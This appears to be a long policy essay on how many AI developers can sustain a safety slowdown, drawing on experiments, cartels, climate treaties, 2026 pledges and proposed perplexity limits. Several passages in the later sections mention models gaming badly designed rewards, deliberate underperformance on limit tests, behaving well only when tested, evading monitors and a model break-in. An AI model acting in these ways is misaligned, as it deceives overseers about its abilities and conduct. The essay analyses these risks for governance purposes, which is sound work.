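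Nobody can gain by cheating in this game, so the only reason to choose a low effort is fear that somebody else will. Even so, the large groups fell to the lowest effort within a few rounds, while most pairs that stayed together reached the highest.

The payoffs help explain why. Suppose everyone chooses either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 is better only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it. In a pair, a player has to be 50% sure of one partner. If the others choose independently, a player in a group of fifteen has to be 95% sure of each of the other fourteen. With the same payoffs, each of five developers would have to be 84% sure of each of the others.

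A real security standard is harder to keep because a developer can also save money by ignoring it. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated game that combines the two problems. Cooperation succeeds only if every player cooperates, and in the basic version cooperating costs a player $9 in the current round whatever the others do. Once everyone cooperates, each player earns $9 more per round than if nobody did. The game lasts three more rounds on average, so the possible gain is $27. A player should therefore start cooperating if there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will too. That requires being at least 33% sure of a single partner, or 69% sure of each of three partners.

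In the first round, about 50% of the students in pairs cooperated, compared with only 3.5% of those in groups of four. Boczoń and colleagues then cut the cost of cooperating from $9 to $1. By the same calculation, a player in a group of four then had to be only 33% sure that each of the others would cooperate, the same as in the original pairs. In the long run, these groups cooperated about as much as the pairs. Shared security tools or a subsidy for the poorer members could therefore make up for a few extra developers in a security agreement.

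Free conversation before the game worked even better. In one version, it raised initial cooperation from under 1% of players to 95%, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80%. But when Boczoń and colleagues changed the game so that cooperation was only just worthwhile, the benefit of talking disappeared. Conversation can give developers confidence in an agreement that already suits them, but it probably won't sustain one if they would gain about as much by cheating as by complying.

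A standard that works even if some members ignore it may get less cooperation than one that needs everyone. In another version of the game, a group of four succeeded if any two players cooperated, but players cooperated less than they did in pairs where both had to. Each had a reason to leave the work to somebody else. An agreement that can tolerate some exceptions should name the developers that must comply.

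These groups had a fixed size from the start. A standard might do better if two or three developers set it up before others join, since Roberto Weber (2006) found that groups behave differently when they grow gradually.

### Sharing safety research

Large groups do much better at producing something that everyone can use. Public goods experiments work like the earlier example in which one developer's restraint benefits all the others. Each player decides how much money to contribute, and each dollar contributed pays every member, including those who gave nothing, a fixed return of, say, 30 cents.

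Mark Isaac and James Walker (1988) found that contributions were lower in groups of ten than in groups of four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas recount that the difference disappeared when the return to each member was kept the same. Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams (1994) tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100, and found that the large groups didn't contribute less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a later experiment by Diederich and colleagues (2016), who divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed significantly more.

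This matches the earlier calculation for incident reports and suggests that developers sharing safety research have little reason to keep their group small. The experiments with a constant return wouldn't apply if developers had to divide a fixed testing budget.

There are far fewer leading AI developers than members in any of these large groups. Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) compared groups of a more similar size, with four and eight members. The groups of eight contributed more than the groups of four when the return to each member was low, but less when it was high. A warning about a serious flaw common to all the developers' systems would have a high return, so a small group might be better at sharing it. For groups of this size, the experiments don't support the patience formula's prediction that sharing gets steadily easier as members join.

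Sharing safety research can also sometimes help a rival win, unlike contributing in laboratory experiments. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Developers may therefore withhold their most useful findings even when each could expect plenty in return.

### From students to companies

*Tacit Collusion*, a statistical review of market experiments, found little sign that researchers had published only the results they expected. It also warns that experiments are only analogous to real markets. For AI, the biggest difference is that a student who cheats in an experiment wins one round, and then everyone starts the next from the same position. None of these experiments offered a permanent lead, so they can't show whether a slowdown would hold if cheating could secure one.

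The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment earned £13.71 on average, and the worst outcome they faced was a smaller payment. Fear of an accident might make AI executives more cooperative than these students, while the prospect of enormous profits might make them less so. The firms in the experiment were also identical and saw every price after each round, whereas AI developers are unequal and can hide a training run for months.

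A student in an experiment also decides alone, while a company has investors who may demand speed and employees who may leak a breach or resign over it. The experiments still give good reason to think that a slowdown would be harder for six developers than for three, and that regular talks would help both groups, but they don't show how likely either group would be to succeed.

### The record of price-fixing cartels

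Cartels are a useful check because they involved real companies, large sums and agreements that had to last for years. They had more members than the laboratory results would suggest. Richard Posner found in 1970 that a "large proportion" of the cartels he studied were in industries that weren't especially concentrated. George Hay and Daniel Kelley reported in 1974 that larger groups often conspired too. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed the research in 2006 and concluded that there was "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion".

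The number of members doesn't clearly predict how long a cartel lasts, either. Levenstein and Suslow found in their survey that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted more than ten. In 2011 they studied 81 international cartels that were active after 1990 and had ended by 2007. Neither the number of members nor the interest rate, a rough measure of impatience, had a significant effect on how long a cartel survived.

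This seems to contradict the experiments, but researchers can study only the cartels that were caught, and usually only those that prosecutors could build a case against. If cartels with many members are easier to catch, they will be overrepresented in the data. The more stable cartels may never appear in it.

Companies that can collude without talking also have less need to form a cartel. Suppose the companies in Fonseca and Normann's experiment faced an expected fine of 50 for talking, measured in the same units as their prices. The average pair would gain only 43 by talking, so it would stay silent and still charge about 50. The average group of four would gain 75, so it would form a cartel. An investigator would find more cartels among groups of four than among pairs, even though pairs collude more easily. The cartel record is therefore weak evidence that the number of companies doesn't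 matter, but better evidence that groups larger than four can sometimes keep an agreement for years, even when they can't ask a court to enforce it.

The American sugar refiners' cartel of 1927 to 1936 looks much like the student markets. Its members talked constantly and often cheated, but they rarely punished each other for cheating, according to a study by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001) that Fonseca and Normann cite. An agreement can survive a few breaches if its members have a forum for resolving them.

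In some ways AI developers would have an easier task than price-fixers. A safety agreement could be public, audited by outsiders and backed by a government, if competition law allowed it. But a cartel raises its members' profits straight away, at their customers' expense. A slowdown would cost developers revenue now in return for a lower risk of an accident later, and some of them may not believe in that risk. So although ten companies once agreed to raise their prices, ten developers might not agree to give up income.

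Why the cartels ended may matter more for AI than how many members they had. Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating destroyed some cartels, but that new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems. Cartels lasted longer when they had an organisation that could revise the terms as conditions changed. AI developers would have to revise their terms much more often than sugar refiners did, because within months a new model can change who leads and what counts as a dangerous experiment.

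## Choosing who must join

Once an organiser knows which developers matter, they can choose between a small coalition and a broad one. A small coalition can agree to demanding terms, such as a six-month halt, but the developers outside it carry on. Broadening the coalition leaves fewer outsiders, but the terms then have to be acceptable to its most reluctant member.

### What the companies have promised so far

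In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, to report publicly on the models' abilities and limits, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that let anyone who obtains them run the model. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024, including Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, none of which was a leading AI developer.

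At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of commitments, and the list later grew to twenty. The signatories included Chinese developers such as Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main promise | Record |
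|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Testing, security and public reports | Uneven, and worst on protecting weights |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Set risk thresholds, and stop if a model can't stay below them | About a dozen published a framework by the end of 2025 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |
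| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Outside assessors with employee-like access | Too early to judge |

The Seoul commitments had the most signatories and, on paper, the strongest promise. They could have both because each company set its own thresholds and could move any it found inconvenient. A broad agreement can therefore sound demanding while leaving the hard decision to each member.

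A short list of members doesn't guarantee demanding terms either. The Accord has no penalties, even though it has only six signatories, all of them American companies according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and holding board reviews only in December. The most intrusive promise in the table, to let outsiders work inside the company, began with one developer that didn't wait for the others.

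### Why demanding agreements stay small

The best-known explanation comes from the economics of environmental treaties, which no court or world government can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that countries keep purely out of self-interest and found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A version with five identical developers shows why. Each chooses how many months to delay a dangerous line of research. Each month of delay by any developer gives all five, including that developer, a benefit of 1 each. Delaying t months also imposes a loss of t²/2 on the developer that delays, so each extra month adds more to its loss than the one before.

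A developer acting alone delays by one month, because it would lose more than it gained from any further delay. Members of a coalition also count the benefit to each other, so each member of a coalition of k developers delays by k months, while developers outside it still delay by one.

| Members | Months each member delays | Each member's payoff | Its payoff if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
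| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The five developers would do best if they all joined, but each would then gain by leaving. A developer that left would save 12 in costs and lose only 8 in benefits, because the other four would still delay, for four months each instead of five. The largest coalition that no member wants to leave has three members, and this would also be true with 200 developers. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) gives the standard result for identical countries as stable coalitions of two or three members.

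The patience threshold made agreements in large groups look more promising because it was based on the assumption that one breach would end the whole agreement. Here, as in the earlier example with ten developers, the loyal members continue the agreement without the free rider.

Barrett's limit depends on the problem. In a later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others. But cooperation among all the world's countries holds only when they have little to gain from it. If a pledge signed by twenty companies holds for years, it may be because they would have done most of what it requires anyway.

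The limit can be tighter when members are unequal. In *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, a country wants to join only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own, because a small country would have to do much more for a benefit that few of its people share. If each AI developer's stake were proportional to its chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google could form a stable pair, but Anthropic wouldn't join them, because their combined 3.3 million H100 equivalents were more than twice Anthropic's 1.2 million. No three of the five large American developers would all meet this condition.

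The number of chips a developer has is a crude measure of its stake in safety. Anthropic, for example, has been keener on a slowdown than its size would predict. Differences between developers can also help them reach an agreement. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, cites research in which differences in costs and benefits allow larger coalitions. This is plausible if those who gain most can compensate those who lose little by holding back. Between AI developers, the compensation might be computing power or access to safety tools.

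The climate model understates the incentive to leave an AI agreement. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves money, but a developer that leaves a slowdown may also take its rivals' customers. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters and argues that emissions would still fall if the talks split into two or three competing treaties. Separate American and Chinese agreements on AI might not work so well, because each side would worry that its own restraint was letting the other take the lead.

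### Agreements that wait for enough members

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Suppose the agreement in the five-developer example takes effect only if all five sign. A developer that refuses then gets 4.5, the payoff when everyone acts alone, instead of the 16.5 it would get if the other four still showed restraint. Signing gives it 12.5, so each developer signs.

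The clause works only if developers expect the others to enforce it. If one developer refuses to join, the other four would get 9 each by going ahead without that developer and 4.5 each by abandoning the agreement. A developer that expects them to drop the clause will therefore refuse. It helps if the members can't easily drop it, for instance because a government has written it into law.

A clause that requires every party to join gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect, and thirty years later it still isn't in force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change was less strict, requiring 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia didn't ratify until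 late 2004, after it had won European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only 11 countries to take effect, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly deny outsiders chips or cloud computing, although only governments and suppliers could do this.

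All three treaties specified how many countries had to join, and also either which countries counted or how much of the problem the members had to cover. A slowdown agreement should do the same. If it took effect after any five signatures, three could come from companies that are not near the front, such as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce. It would be better to require signatures from every developer less than, say, six months behind the front. By the earlier estimates, that would mean between three and six companies in late 2026, and a neutral body would have to decide the doubtful cases.

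### How long the leaders can slow down alone

If the leaders won't wait for everyone to join, they need to know how long their lead will last. Suppose they are nine months ahead of every developer outside their coalition. If they halt completely and the outsiders keep their pace, the outsiders catch up in nine months. If the leaders continue at half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts 18 months.

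In both cases, by the time the outsiders catch up, the leaders are nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. The size of their lead determines how much total delay they can accept before being caught, so they can only choose how quickly to use it up.

The budget is larger if outsiders rely on distillation or other ways of copying the leaders. Suppose half of the outsiders' progress comes from their own work and half from copying, and the copying slows in proportion to the leaders' pace. Then the outsiders drop to half speed if the leaders halt, and to three-quarters speed if the leaders slow to half.

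| Leaders' pace | Time until outsiders catch up, without copying | Time until outsiders catch up, if half their progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 9 months | 18 months |
| Quarter speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half speed | 18 months | 36 months |

Copying doubles the leaders' budget from nine months to 18. In general, the budget is L/a, where L is the lead in months and a is the share of their progress that the outsiders make on their own.

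The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, because outsiders could keep learning for a while from models the leaders had already released. If the outsiders kept up full speed for three months and then fell to half speed, a halt could last 15 months instead of 18. The leaders might also want to resume before the outsiders caught up. Keeping a three-month lead would shorten the longest possible halt from nine months to six if the outsiders weren't copying the leaders, and from 18 months to 12 if they were.

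Nine months is a generous starting point. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Those figures imply that Chinese developers would then move at a third to two-thirds of their present speed. President Trump gave a higher estimate in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

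Leaders could also widen their lead before they halt. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping copying and the evasion of chip export controls. In the example, if the leaders blocked copying for six months while working at full speed, the outsiders would fall three more months behind. A lead of 12 months would then allow a halt of up to two years. But those six months of work would bring dangerous capabilities closer, so this makes sense only if the danger isn't yet acute.

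A thief who took the best model's weights would close the gap at once, which could leave a coalition no time to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. A coalition that planned to slow down for a year would do well to improve its security first.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used them for safety work. A nine-month lead provides at most half of that maximum without copying. This is a good reason not to stop at a coalition of leaders, and the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* gets wider in three steps:

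1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once and alone.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify them.

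Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but it makes sense because the first step needs nobody's consent and sets up the checks that later members would want before trusting the others.

Within about a day, the leaders of three of Anthropic's main rivals replied. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path but still needed details worked out, and he connected it to Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry standards body.

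Only Altman's reply contained a commitment, and it concerned the first step. None of the three named a limit their company would accept if the others did too. Their replies still help an organiser, because a developer that has publicly endorsed a slowdown will find it more awkward to refuse an invitation to discuss one.

The US government was much less receptive. Trump called the executives' warnings "a hoax" and said that whoever wins AI, wins, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models can slow down without anybody's permission. He added that they have a selfish reason to do so, because they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

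Sacks is right that liability gives a company some reason to be careful on its own. But liability covers only harm that a court can trace to the company and that the company can afford to pay for, and a catastrophe may meet neither condition. Liability also doesn't stop a company from losing customers to faster rivals while it waits.

Congress could act without waiting for the companies to agree, but its leaders were divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation could help China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action.

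### China's objection to a club

Amodei's second step includes tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. His third step is to ask China to cooperate. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like, from Beijing's point of view, with a country that is restricting China's access to computing power.

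The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more diplomatic. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive development. Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance* adds that he criticised exclusive blocs because they would hold back innovation, especially in developing countries. Xinhua's brief account doesn't include this criticism.

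China's objection that American export controls are an obstacle to safety points to a real drawback of starting with a club, although China has an interest in saying so. The club's members can slow down for longer if they keep outsiders weak, but outsiders who expect to be kept weak have less reason to join later and more reason to build their own chips. A club that hoped to include China eventually could state in advance what China would have to do to get the controls relaxed, such as allowing inspections of large data centres. Without such an offer, the second step probably makes the third harder.

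The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. At their September summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Before another meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

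None of these terms requires either country to give up its position in the race. The models and experiments in earlier sections suggested that an agreement to share warnings can work with more members than an agreement to slow down, and the same seems to be true of rival governments. China could therefore join an agreement on incidents from the start, even if the first slowdown included only American companies.

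### Domestic rules or a treaty first

The AI Futures Project would start with American law. The US government could impose a slowdown on its own companies without their consent or China's, and the group thinks this would need almost no preparation. The simplest version is a temporary pause. A longer-lasting version would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

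In response to the usual objection that China would win, the AI Futures Project argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, by giving it less to copy, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close. China might also introduce similar rules for its own safety. If it didn't, the United States would at least have learned how to apply such rules before trying to negotiate a treaty.

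Speeding up again may be harder than this suggests. By the time China had nearly caught up, the United States would have lost most of its margin for error, and its companies would be racing with more dangerous systems than before. The group itself expects domestic rules to provide at most about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) start with a treaty. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would monitor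 those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent together outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps two years before somebody else did. The agreement therefore has to bind almost everyone, but only the United States and China would run it at first, through an executive council. Scher and colleagues want few parties to be able to change the terms, so that the coalition can respond quickly. Other countries would join for security and access to AI, and sanctions could pressure those that refused.

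This design avoids a choice between a small agreement and a broad one, since few parties negotiate and many comply. But the two founders have to agree first, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't yet exist. VOA's report in November that Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology supports their view.

The two groups disagree less than their proposals suggest, since the AI Futures Project also prefers an international agreement and would move to one as early as possible. Whether to start with domestic rules or a treaty depends largely on how much time safety research needs. Domestic rules that gain a year for careful work are worth having even if China never joins, provided a year would make a large difference. If the work will take decades, they matter mainly as a step towards a treaty.

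Waiting for a treaty also carries risk. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread and that AI may begin to improve itself so quickly that nobody can verify an agreement. This is a reason to start work on verification now, and a government could start on domestic rules at the same time.

### The case against a small group

A small group of developers may find it easier to agree to slow down, though outsiders remain free to continue. But that group would also control a technology that everyone else depends on. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers the extreme case in which Western countries merge their leading projects into one. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure.

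If a single project decided not to sell to the public, no Western competitor would do so instead. The project could keep its best systems for itself and the government it worked with. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where someone builds an AI system that covertly serves a particular person or faction. Rival companies employ people with the skill to discover this and a motive to expose it. A single project would leave fewer such people outside it, which would make a coup easier.

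Having fewer rivals also makes it less likely that someone will catch ordinary carelessness. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of noticing and publicising a leader's dangerous practice, independently of the others. With four rivals instead of one, the chance that at least one does so rises to 76%. The break-in by OpenAI's models supports the general point, because an outside company, Hugging Face, detected it first.

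The merger might not improve safety enough to justify it. Western companies would stop racing each other, but teams inside the project could still compete, and China might respond by merging its own efforts and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, but it would attract more serious attacks. Competition also sometimes improves safety, as when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

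One reply is that a merged project could have built-in safeguards, such as licensing its models to many companies and limiting its own political activity. Forethought considers these weaker than competition, because a company that mistreats its customers loses them to a rival, while a project with enormous power could abandon a rule it disliked.

A stronger reply is that five companies that sign an agreement would remain separate. They would still compete for customers and could still expose each other. If they agreed only on how to contain experiments and when to stop them, most of the benefits of competition would remain. The danger grows as the agreement covers more. Companies that meet every week to discuss their most advanced models could come to protect each other's secrets, and a rule against publishing warnings without the group's consent would remove the check that comes from having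 several companies.

Smaller companies' complaint that the leaders will use safety rules to shut them out applies here too. Sacks, a technology investor and political ally of Trump, called this "regulatory capture". He is not neutral, but the complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even sincere founders will tend to write rules that suit companies like their own.

An organiser can reduce this risk through the terms of the agreement. A rule that applies only to developers near the front places no burden on a small company until it gets there, and newcomers would have less to complain about if they could join on the same terms as the founders. Giving people outside the industry a say in the rules would also help, since neither founders nor newcomers have much reason to protect the public from developers as a group.

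Forethought's argument is therefore stronger against some small coalitions than others. An organiser should be most reluctant to reduce the number of developers, by merging companies or driving them out, because lost competitors are hard to bring back. Asking the existing developers to accept the same limit on dangerous experiments carries much less of that risk, and they can lift the limit if it proves to be a mistake.

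## Choosing terms that can be checked

A limit on dangerous experiments is useful only if the members can tell when one of them has reached it. An inspector can check some terms mainly from dates. For Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, those are the dates when the company finished the model and when its researchers started using it. A limit on how capable a model may become is much harder to check, because every member has to accept the same scale. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about what that scale should be.

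### Pausing when a model fails a test

Developers can do without a scale if they agree to act on failed tests. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
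3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pause here means that developers would stop training, hold back releases, restrict customers' access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model after its release, so members would have to stop releasing the weights of their best models. Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, would need a different business model before it could join.

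Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause:

- **Public pressure.** Pausing is voluntary, and a developer that carries on risks its reputation.
- **A joint agreement.** Developers commit in advance to pause under stated conditions. If the commitment is legally binding, breaking it could make a developer liable.
- **A shared auditor.** One organisation tests every member's models, and all members pause if any model fails.
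- **The law.** Developers must run the tests and must pause if they find dangerous abilities.

The shared auditor has a practical advantage in a larger group because it applies the same tests to everyone and can pass on warnings without the developers contacting each other. Under the voluntary version, outsiders may never learn that a developer skipped the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, or giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff.

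More members also mean more pauses. Suppose each developer has a model fail the tests once every two years, each failure stops everyone for two months, and the pauses never overlap. Five developers would spend five months of every year paused, and nine would spend nine months. The real figures would probably be lower, since similar models tend to acquire the same abilities at about the same time and one pause could deal with several models. But each new member could still cause more pauses, and the members might respond by making the tests so lenient that nobody fails.

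A developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Under this scheme, reporting a failure makes the rivals pause too, so a developer has less reason to hide one. It can still avoid a pause by not testing for the danger, so someone outside the company needs to know whether it ran the tests.

Alaga and Schuett do not define how badly a model must do to fail, or which other models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The word "sufficiently" makes the statement easy to accept, but negotiators would have to replace it with a test score.

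### A limit on how well models predict text

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would put a number on the limit, using a measure called perplexity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers run the model on a text of N tokens that it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. They usually report the logarithm:

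log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower scores are better.

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI gives scores for several generations of the company's models. The scores measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

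| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

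One milestone that could allow developers to pass the agreed score is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to test a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to look for flaws in the argument that it is safe, by the time anyone first uses one.

The reason for haste is that AI may soon speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries could come as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply however a model was improved, whereas a limit on computing power would miss a developer finding a way to train a much better model on the same chips.

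Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so negotiators would be choosing a limit without knowing what models could do above or below it. They also don't know the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. If that minimum is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. A limit that looks cautious if the minimum is 0.30 could therefore allow a very large advance if it is 0.60.

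On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the idea into company policy. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They asked every leading developer to join OpenAI in committing to never build superintelligence at all rather than build it in a way that gives up human control.

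Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. For now, the only part of the proposal that anybody could check is OpenAI's commitment to publish its own scores, which gives rivals useful information about its progress.

### Anthropic's objection

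Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone is a poor limit, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
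|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining score limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3's capability score was 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining score, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

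thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress developers made in that period. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, however, so the same limit would be much more restrictive today.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training are badly designed, a model can learn to get a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. If perplexity is used to decide who may continue, developers also have a reason to manipulate it, and a developer near the limit would want its model to do worse on the test. If it knew that the test text was computer code, it could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

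These objections are strong against perplexity alone, but Pachocki had conceded the point about reasoning, and both of OpenAI's proposals combine perplexity with other measurements. There is also a reason to restrict pretraining even when it is a poor guide to overall ability: Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If a limit is meant to keep models monitorable, it might not be so strange for it to stop GPT-4.5 before o3, since much of o3's extra ability came from reasoning in text that people could read.

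Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability tests on finished models
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors based inside each company
- a waiting period before a developer uses its newest model to build the next one

This combination would be harder to evade than a single number, but it gives negotiators more to argue about. A developer might pass one measure and fail another, so negotiators would have to decide whether one failure is enough to stop it. Some of the tests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's larger recent models got lower scores, which are better, on an automated test for misalignment (2.67 for Fable 5.2, compared with 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5). But Kaplan notes that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model could therefore pass by behaving well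 only during the test.

Altman had already suggested a way to cover reinforcement learning. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said in September that OpenAI writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. An agreement could combine a perplexity limit with a required safety case for these runs. An independent reviewer would then have to judge the safety case, and also whether the company was right to exempt a run as too small.

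### Comparing figures from different developers

Perplexity scores from two companies usually can't be compared directly, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with −ln p summing to 200 for each. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its average per token is 0.80. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its average is 1.00. A rule that stops any model with an average below 0.90 would stop the first model and allow the second.

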